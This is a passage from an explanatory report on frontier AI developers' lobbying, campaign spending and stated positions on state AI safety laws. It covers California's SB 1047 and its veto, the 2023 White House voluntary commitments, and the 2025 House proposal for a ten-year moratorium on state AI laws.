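# Frontier AI developers' political spending and positions on state AI safety laws, 2024–2026

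## What the developers had promised, and how US lobbying and election money work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, US states, led by California and New York, wrote the first laws aimed specifically at these companies. Whether a law covers a company usually depends on how much computation the company used to train a model (10^26 operations is a common threshold) and on its revenue. The developers wrote letters on the bills, worked through trade associations and asked Congress to override state law. Some of them, or their executives, also funded election campaigns.

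Many of the same executives had spent 2023 telling Congress and the public that government ought to regulate AI. Whether the later conduct fits the earlier statements depends on what exactly they said, and on how much US disclosure rules let an outsider see. Six companies matter most:

- OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and Dario Amodei runs it.
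- Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Sundar Pichai heads both companies.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published the weights of many of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive.
- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, trains models of its own and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Its president, Brad Smith, usually speaks for it on policy.
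- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok chatbot.

### What the executives said in 2023

Supporting regulation in principle commits a company to little, because it can still object to every particular bill. Supporting a specific mechanism, such as a licence, commits it to more, and supporting a named proposal commits it to more still. The 2023 statements include all three kinds of support.

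Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk were the least specific. Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* in May that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well" (Fortune, 2023). On the second ground, he could oppose almost any bill as bad regulation. On September 13 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a closed meeting with technology executives called the AI Insight Forum. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, agreed there that "Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". Musk told reporters that it was "important for us to have a referee", according to Fortune (2023), and he called for a federal department of AI, according to Parisi (2023) in *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum*. His proposal was more specific than anything Pichai or Zuckerberg offered, but he didn't say what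 powers or duties the department should have. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. Since nobody in that setting would have answered no, the show of hands is weak evidence of any one company's position.

Altman was more concrete when he testified on May 16 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he called regulation "essential" and wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain threshold of capabilities. He was less tentative when senators questioned him. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence, Altman answered, "We've been calling for this" (Hendrix, 2023,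 *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for specific reforms, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

Another industry witness at the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how licensing could work, Altman said that it was not meant for what models could do at the time. He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most tasks, and he said that this might take a long time. A company can therefore oppose a licence for its current models without contradicting his testimony.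 Opposing independent audits is harder to reconcile with it, because he put no such condition on them.

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) recommended a "testing and auditing regime" that would require new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee it, and he wanted legislation to make the tests mandatory for all models. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". The only legislative proposal he named with approval, the National AI Research Resource, would fund research and would not bind developers.

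Microsoft came closest to supporting a named rule. Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for AI legislation that, as GeekWire summarised it, would set up an independent oversight body and make companies register and obtain licences for "high risk" AI. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, told their subcommittee on September 12 that "Microsoft supports this approach", but warned that many important details still had to be settled. He also proposed requiring developers to build "safety brakes" into AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and allowing such systems to run only in licensed data centres. As one of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft would have been bound by the licence, but the requirement would have weighed more heavily on smaller competitors, so its support for licensing, like Altman's, may not have been purely self-denying.

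None of these statements, including Smith's, endorsed the actual text of a safety bill, because the Blumenthal-Hawley framework was still an outline. OpenAI had already faced proposed binding rules in Europe. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed EU officials during 2022 not to class its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the EU AI Act, a category with heavier duties. In the United States, the first big test of developers' positions on binding legislation was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

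### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's archive copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House (2023) added eight more companies on September 12. xAI, which Musk had announced in July, was in neither group, so it cannot be held to these commitments.

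The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm, including on biological and cyber risks and on self-replication;
2. share information on risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against theft and insiders;
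4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations and its limits;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any released by July 2023, including GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. The signatories therefore agreed to a text that treated binding rules on testing, security and public reporting as the expected next step, but they did not agree to any particular rule or say whether Congress or the states should write it.

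As VentureBeat noted at the time, nobody could enforce the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but promises to "invest in" security or "prioritize" research are vague enough to make such a case difficult. The first and sixth items are the firmest and come closest to the requirements of a transparency law, which makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents but does not limit the models themselves.

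### How a state bill becomes law, and where a company can step in

In California, a member of the Assembly or the Senate introduces a bill. Policy committees hear it, an appropriations committee weighs its cost and can shelve it without debate, and the full chamber votes. The second chamber repeats the sequence. If it changes the text, the first chamber must agree to the changes. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or lets it become law without a signature. New York's process is much the same until both houses have passed a bill. The governor then often negotiates changes to the text and signs the bill on the understanding that the legislature will enact those changes, known as chapter amendments, early the next year.

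A company can try to influence a state bill at every stage. Its lobbyists can talk to the bill's author before the bill is drafted. They can send letters to committees, testify, and offer to drop their opposition in return for amendments. Once both chambers have passed the bill, the company needs to persuade only the governor, and this lobbying happens largely out of public view. If the governor signs the bill, the company can sue, seek amendments in a later session, ask Congress to override the law, or spend money to change who sits in the legislature.

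The clearest public record of all this is the registered position, the stance that a company or group files on a bill. In California, committee staff publish an analysis before each hearing that names the organisations that have sent letters for or against the bill. The usual stances are "support", "support if amended", "oppose unless amended" and "oppose". A company may file "oppose unless amended" whether it would accept nine-tenths of a bill or wants amendments that would leave nothing of it, and only its letter shows which. A position also applies to the version of the bill on the day of filing, and the text may change a dozen times afterwards. A company may also file nothing while a trade association to which it pays dues files "oppose".

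### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state AI laws by saying so in a statute, and courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order.

The most important question is whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious safety incidents within 30 days, when State A already required a report within 15 days and State B within 60. Under floor preemption, the 30-day deadline would replace State B's weaker one, but State A could still enforce its stricter one. Under ceiling preemption, State A could no longer enforce its 15-day deadline, and the deadline would be 30 days everywhere.

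The scope of preemption matters nearly as much. Suppose State A also requires a yearly third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety practices, and the federal statute does not mention audits. The audit requirement survives if Congress preempts only state rules on incident reports. If Congress preempts all state rules on the safety of frontier models, the requirement disappears and nothing federal replaces it. A moratorium goes further by barring states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, and it need not come with any federal rule.

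Companies usually defend preemption with the patchwork argument, which holds that differing state laws burden developers so much that one national rule is needed. This argument supports a federal ceiling, because a floor would leave stricter state laws, and therefore the differences, in place. A company that says "We support a federal standard" hasn't fully stated its position until it specifies which kind. Neither Altman's nor Amodei's written testimony in 2023 addressed this question.

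### Lobbying reports and trade associations

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that lobbies the federal government must file a report every quarter. The report gives the total spent, the issues and bills, the names of the company's lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to give the company's position on a bill, the amount spent on each bill or the legislators it met. A report that lists a preemption bill therefore does not show whether the company's lobbyists fought the bill or helped draft it. Companies may also choose between two legal definitions of lobbying when they calculate the total, so two companies' totals may not cover the same work. Companies report state lobbying separately. California requires employers of lobbyists to report their spending and the bills they worked on, but not their positions.

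A trade association lobbies for its member companies and files reports and positions under its own name. CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress are three that often take part in fights over AI bills. Members pay dues, and the association normally does not publish which members asked for a position or which ones objected. This makes it hard to hold a particular member responsible for an association's letter, since the member may have pushed for it, tolerated it or argued against it internally and lost. Still, a company that disagrees can say so in public or leave.

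### Election money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs emerged from two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*. Most of their money goes to independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate, made independently of the candidate's campaign. Companies and individuals may give to super PACs unless they are federal contractors, though a contractor's executives may give their own money.

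A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on issues and elections. Election work must not be its main purpose, which lawyers commonly take to mean less than half of its spending. The group can run an advertisement that praises or attacks a politician's record on AI, and if the advertisement doesn't ask people to vote for or against them, it may not count as an independent expenditure.

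| | Must disclose | Can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Company lobbying in Washington | Quarterly total, bills, lobbyists, chambers and agencies | Its position, spending per bill, legislators it met |
| Trade association | Its own lobbying total and bills | Which members wanted a position |
| Super PAC | Donors above $200 and all spending, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | The people behind a donor that is itself a non-profit |
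| 501(c)(4) | A yearly tax return; independent expenditures, to the FEC | The names of most donors |

Reporting delays also limit what voters can know before an election. A super PAC must report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election, but it reports its donors on a slower schedule. If a donation arrives in the final three weeks, voters may not learn who funded the resulting advertisements until after the vote. A 501(c)(4)'s tax return may appear almost a year after the end of the year it covers. Spending on state legislative races follows each state's own rules and does not appear in FEC records.

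Super PACs and 501(c)(4)s can also work together. Suppose a company gives $5 million to a 501(c)(4) for its general work, and the 501(c)(4) later gives $2 million to a super PAC, which buys advertisements against a candidate for Congress who wrote a state AI law. The FEC filings will show the advertisements, the candidate and the 501(c)(4) as the donor, but not the company. Federal law forbids giving in another's name, so the company may not use the non-profit merely to pass money to the super PAC, but an unrestricted gift is difficult to challenge. When money goes through a 501(c)(4), the public often knows only what the donor chooses to announce. Leading the Future, the AI industry network that appeared in August 2025, pairs a super PAC with a 501(c)(4).

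## California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No comparable bill had gotten that far in any US state.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. He had published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, which would have required developers to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, sponsors are outside organisations that promote a bill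 and often help to write it.

### The duties in the final text

The bill changed several times, and people often argued about outdated versions. The version that both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further on new data) counts as the developer of a new covered model if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute.

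The duties aim to prevent "critical harms". These are mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere does not count. A developer's obligations follow the life of a model:

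1. Before training starts, the developer must secure the model against theft and misuse. It must also be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which means stopping the training and every copy of the model that it controls. It must write and publish a safety and security protocol that describes its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety.
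2. Before release, it must assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let an outsider repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It may not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remains.
3. Every year, it must review the protocol and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance that its chief technology officer or a more senior officer has signed. From 2026 it must also hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.
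4. If a safety incident occurs, such as the theft of model weights, it must tell the attorney general within 72 hours.

A developer does not need the state's permission at any of these steps. It decides whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, and the attorney general can challenge that decision in court. This is a lighter system than the licensing agency Altman proposed to senators in May 2023, though it includes the independent audits he also asked for.

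The attorney general could seek a fine only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court could also award damages. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols.

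The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation if they reported concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. They needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking these rules, or that any of its models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Legislators widened these clauses in June 2024 on a committee's recommendation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Workers at Google and OpenAI had published a letter on the subject shortly before.

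The bill also applied to companies that rent out very large computing clusters, including Microsoft and Google. They would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's training or models.

### What the August amendments removed

The version the Assembly's appropriations committee received that summer was stricter. It would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance on safety protocols. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and certain false statements to the state could have counted as perjury. The state could also have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred.

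On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, with the position "support if amended". It proposed that the state require developers to publish a protocol and be honest about it, without specifying what the protocol must contain. If a weak protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic called this deterrence, as opposed to "pre-harm enforcement". The committee passed an amended bill on August 15, and Wiener said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

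| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency and a new nine-member board took over some of its powers |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in deciding liability | Yes |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Yes |
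| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly: fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can ask a court to enforce any duty |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million |
| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | No |
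| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the protocol or false statements about it | No |
| Delete the catch-all category of comparable harms | No |

Others besides Anthropic influenced these changes. Start-up investors had attacked the criminal penalties, and open-source software advocates had complained about the treatment of fine-tuning. Still, Anthropic got most of the changes it had called essential, and those it did not get were mostly narrower in scope.

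### What the developers told lawmakers

Anthropic's July letter promised support only if the legislature made every change on its list. On August 21, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between Anthropic's version and the original, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He listed remaining problems, including the attorney general's power to seek injunctions and the uncertain role of auditors, but called the burden on companies like Anthropic feasible. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so reports that Anthropic "supported" or "endorsed" SB 1047 overstate its position, although its judgement was more favourable than any that OpenAI, Google or Meta put in writing.

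Anthropic's position had also shifted since 2023. That year Amodei told senators he wanted mandatory safety tests before release, overseen by a federal agency. In July 2024 the company opposed state enforcement of what a protocol contained, because it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own protocol to a product. It argued that early rules could lock in poor practices. The August letter allowed that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next bill, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was harsher than its 2024 assessment to Newsom, which praised the final bill for leaving the details of protocols to the companies.

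OpenAI opposed the bill outright, also on August 21. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the company supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely but that only the federal government should regulate them. OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that weapons risks are a national security matter on which federal agencies have the expertise, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon would leave the states to deal with deepfakes, bias in hiring, data centres and power plants.

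Wiener said the same day that the letter didn't criticise a single provision, according to the copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki. This is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new board, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and never said that a particular duty was unworkable. The letter also named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which it described as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing and funding AI education. OpenAI was asking California to wait for a federal law, but none of these bills would have required it to test a model, publish a protocol or accept an audit, as SB 1047 would have.

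Google registered "oppose unless amended", which left room for a deal, as Anthropic's position did, but it did not say after the August amendments that the bill had become worth passing. Meta filed a letter of concerns in June. According to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they are not equipped to prevent. He thought that developers would then stop publishing their models openly and that a few companies would control the market. Microsoft did not endorse the bill, although Brad Smith had told senators a year earlier that the company supported licences for high-risk AI, a stricter requirement than any in SB 1047.

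Elon Musk supported the bill. On August 26 he wrote on X, his social network, that it was a "tough call" but that California should "probably" pass it, and he pointed to his long record of calling for AI regulation. He did not mention any specific provision. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed taking the opposite side from the company. But he also had something to lose, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California and would have bound xAI as well.

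Some of the developers' current and former staff disagreed with the companies. The Nation (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and publicly criticised it, backed the bill and predicted that the harm to AI progress forecast by critics would "fail to materialize". On September 9, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging him to sign it. They were a small fraction of the workforce, but they included people who had worked on the models in question and thought the required tests feasible.

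### Trade associations, investors and members of Congress

The California Chamber of Commerce led a business coalition against the bill from the start. CCIA, to which Google and Meta belong, published the coalition's letters. On March 26, the Chamber (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. After the August amendments, the Chamber told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. When the coalition asked Newsom for a veto in September, the Chamber (2024) again said that no amendment could have helped. Google's "oppose unless amended" position implied that some version of the bill would be acceptable, while the coalition told legislators that none would be.

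The August alert also cited the 2023 White House commitments, which it said many coalition members had signed, as evidence that industry preferred a national approach. But the signatories had intended those commitments to be replaced by binding regulations, so citing them against a binding bill contradicts their purpose, unless "regulations" meant only federal ones.

NetChoice (2024), another trade association whose members include Google and Meta, went further and told Newsom that the bill's harms were "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had in 2024, and Anthropic agreed that most existing systems could not do it. But Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in one to three years, and a law passed only after the first mass-casualty event would be too late to prevent it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Newsom, as did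 the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), which requested a veto on September 12 on behalf of hundreds of investment firms.

Venture investors ran the most public campaign. Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion, set up a website called stopsb1047.com with a form letter for voters to send, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter backed by more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their products. Wiener called this "completely and utterly untrue" in Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). He was right about the text, because the bill's only criminal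 exposure was for perjury, which requires knowingly lying, and the August amendments removed that too. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Wiener had published an open letter rebutting both firms, and quoted him as saying, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

Supporters of SB 1047 often cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely voters backed the bill, but the result deserves caution because the Center for AI Safety, itself a supporter, commissioned the poll. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, supported the bill, though other prominent researchers opposed it.

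The most damaging opposition may have come from Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned him in a letter on August 7 that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi then called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI cited both Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter a few days later. On August 19 the eight members told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the amendments had improved the bill but that "substantial problems" remained (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

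### The objections against the amended text

Opponents kept returning to a few arguments, and the amendments had weakened some of them much more than others.

OpenAI's argument about federal competence has some force. California would have had to write rules for auditors without the technical staff of the federal AI Safety Institute. To limit the problem, the bill required developers to consider federal guidance, exempted products under federal contracts from conflicting duties, and gave way wherever federal law preempted it. The patchwork of state laws was also only a forecast in August 2024, because no state had yet passed a law on frontier models. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that Wiener doubted Congress would act at all. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that federal regulation might be best in theory, but that Congress would not act in time.

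The claims about start-ups do not match the bill's final text well. The bill would have covered a company only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. Critics warned that the state could lower the threshold later. From 2027 the agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts. As computing got cheaper, the dollar threshold would have exempted more training runs each year. For example, the bill would not have covered a run of 2 × 10^26 operations if its cost fell to $80 million. The bill could still have affected a start-up indirectly if a large developer had decided not to release a model the start-up wanted to build on.

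The final text requires a developer to shut down only the copies it controls. This answers opponents' objection that a "kill switch" would make open release impossible because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. However, the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm extends to "derivatives", which include unmodified copies and copies from which someone has removed the safeguards by means other than fine-tuning. Oddly, the definition, taken literally, also includes fine-tuned copies on which someone spent more than $10 million but leaves out cheaper ones. Either way, a company that publishes its weights must judge in advance what strangers might do with them, and unlike the provider of a closed service, it cannot cut off a user afterwards.

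Sherman was therefore right that the bill would burden Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether open release raises the risk of catastrophe, because if it does, the extra burden follows from the bill's purpose. In 2024 the effect was still some way off, since Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's own figure, well under the threshold.

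The complaint about liability before harm was strong in July, when the bill would have exposed a developer with a thin protocol to large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong. In the final version, the attorney general could only ask a court to order that developer to comply. Anthropic still called this a "vector for overreach", which is fair, because an injunction could delay a release worth far more than any fine. The California Chamber of Commerce's September claim that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability" is much weaker. The bill's main duties required reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, and a late report or an unpublished protocol could lead to a fine only if it had caused harm or an imminent threat.

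Several House members also objected that developers would have to follow federal testing standards that did not exist. The bill's campaign replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the text did not require this and that NIST had published draft guidance in July. The bill would have required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

Senator Scott Wiener usually argued that the bill merely put the companies' promises into law, and his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* said it "codifies commitments" that the largest companies had made voluntarily. That was true of the tests on biological and cyber risks and of public reporting, and Anthropic noted that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. But no company had promised to accept yearly outside audits, new liability or wider protection for whistleblowers. A developer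 could support everything it had signed and still object to those parts, as Anthropic roughly did in its letters. OpenAI and the trade associations could have done the same in August but opposed the whole bill.

### The votes and the veto

The opposition did not come close to stopping the bill in the legislature. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's office had announced slightly different counts, probably because members may add votes after a roll call. Rivas, to whom the House Democrats had appealed, and Wicks both voted for the bill, according to the vote list in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial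 Intelligence Models Act*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he argued that regulating models based on their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying the same strict standards to basic functions and high-risk settings. He wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

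Newsom's stated reasons differed from the developers'. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. His objection about model size also conflicted with the industry's position, since a law that covered small but dangerous models would apply to the start-ups that investors said they were defending. The lobbying may still have persuaded him for reasons he left out of his veto message, but most of it happened in private during September, so outsiders can't tell.

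Senator Scott Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office. He said that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be amended. Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each chamber. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were short of the 54 needed. California's legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades.

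On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. The group nevertheless recommended that developers disclose more about safety, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53, in *What They Are Saying*, as putting those recommendations into law.

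## The attempt to bar state AI laws for ten years, 2025

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California without a law on frontier models, but the developers expected more bills, and in 2025 several asked the federal government to bar states from regulating such models. Their first opportunity was the public comment period for the AI Action Plan, which President Trump ordered his advisers to write soon after he took office in January. NITRD, the federal research programme that collected the comments until March 15, published 10,068 of them.

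### What the developers asked the White House for

OpenAI (2025) put state law first among its policy proposals. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. He proposed that developers work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and that the department help test their models. In return, participating companies would get easier access to government contracts, intelligence about threats, and protection from state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

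OpenAI did not want binding federal rules, but a footnote in Lehane's submission acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress. OpenAI was therefore asking for a statute that would remove state duties without creating federal ones. Meyer (2025) wrote in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, which is true only of binding rules.

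Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's proposal with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. In 2023 he had said that licences should be required only as AI approached artificial general intelligence. Lehane's opening paragraph said that the American AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence". By OpenAI's own account the time for licences was getting close, but it proposed a voluntary scheme.

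Google asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). This was broader than OpenAI's request, because a law can affect a frontier model without concerning its security. Google accepted that government might regulate particular uses of AI where the need was clear, but it proposed voluntary federal evaluations for the models themselves. It opposed both making developers responsible for their customers' misuse and mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

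Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that most of Meta's submission defended open models against export controls and other restrictions. The warning about state rules was not itself a request for Congress to override them, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, lists Meta among the companies that advocated preemption in 2025.

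PYMNTS listed no request on state law from Microsoft or Anthropic. Microsoft wanted more electricity, access to government data, laws against deepfake fraud and better training for workers. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and a federal capacity to test powerful models for cyber and biological risks. Amodei had gone further in 2023, when he told senators that such tests should be mandatory.

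### The moratorium in the House bill

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried most of Trump's legislative programme. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any new or existing law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time.

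The House exempted:

- laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits and similar procedures;
- laws that treated AI in the same way as other systems that do a comparable job;
- reasonable fees that covered costs and fell equally on AI and other systems;
- laws that carried criminal penalties, an exemption that the House added shortly before the vote.

A state could therefore have kept enforcing a ban on hiring discrimination that applied equally to recruiters and computer programs, but not a law that made employers audit their hiring software. SB 1047 would have been unenforceable even if Newsom had signed it, because its duties applied only to AI models. The last exemption would have given states an incentive to attach criminal penalties to their AI laws, even though such penalties had been one of the industry's main objections to SB 1047.

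In March, OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws on frontier models. The House moratorium was much broader. It also covered software that screens job applicants, sets insurance prices or imitates a singer's voice, and it put no federal rule, even a voluntary one, in place of the state laws. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

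### Who lobbied for it

The companies' public statements were more cautious than the House text. On May 8, a few days before the House committee released it, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" or some other form of preemption. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but that one light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. Cruz also asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval, like the European Union's, would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question assumed that such a system would do harm, and the EU does not license general-purpose models. Even so, Altman did not offer his own 2023 proposal for a licensing agency as an alternative.

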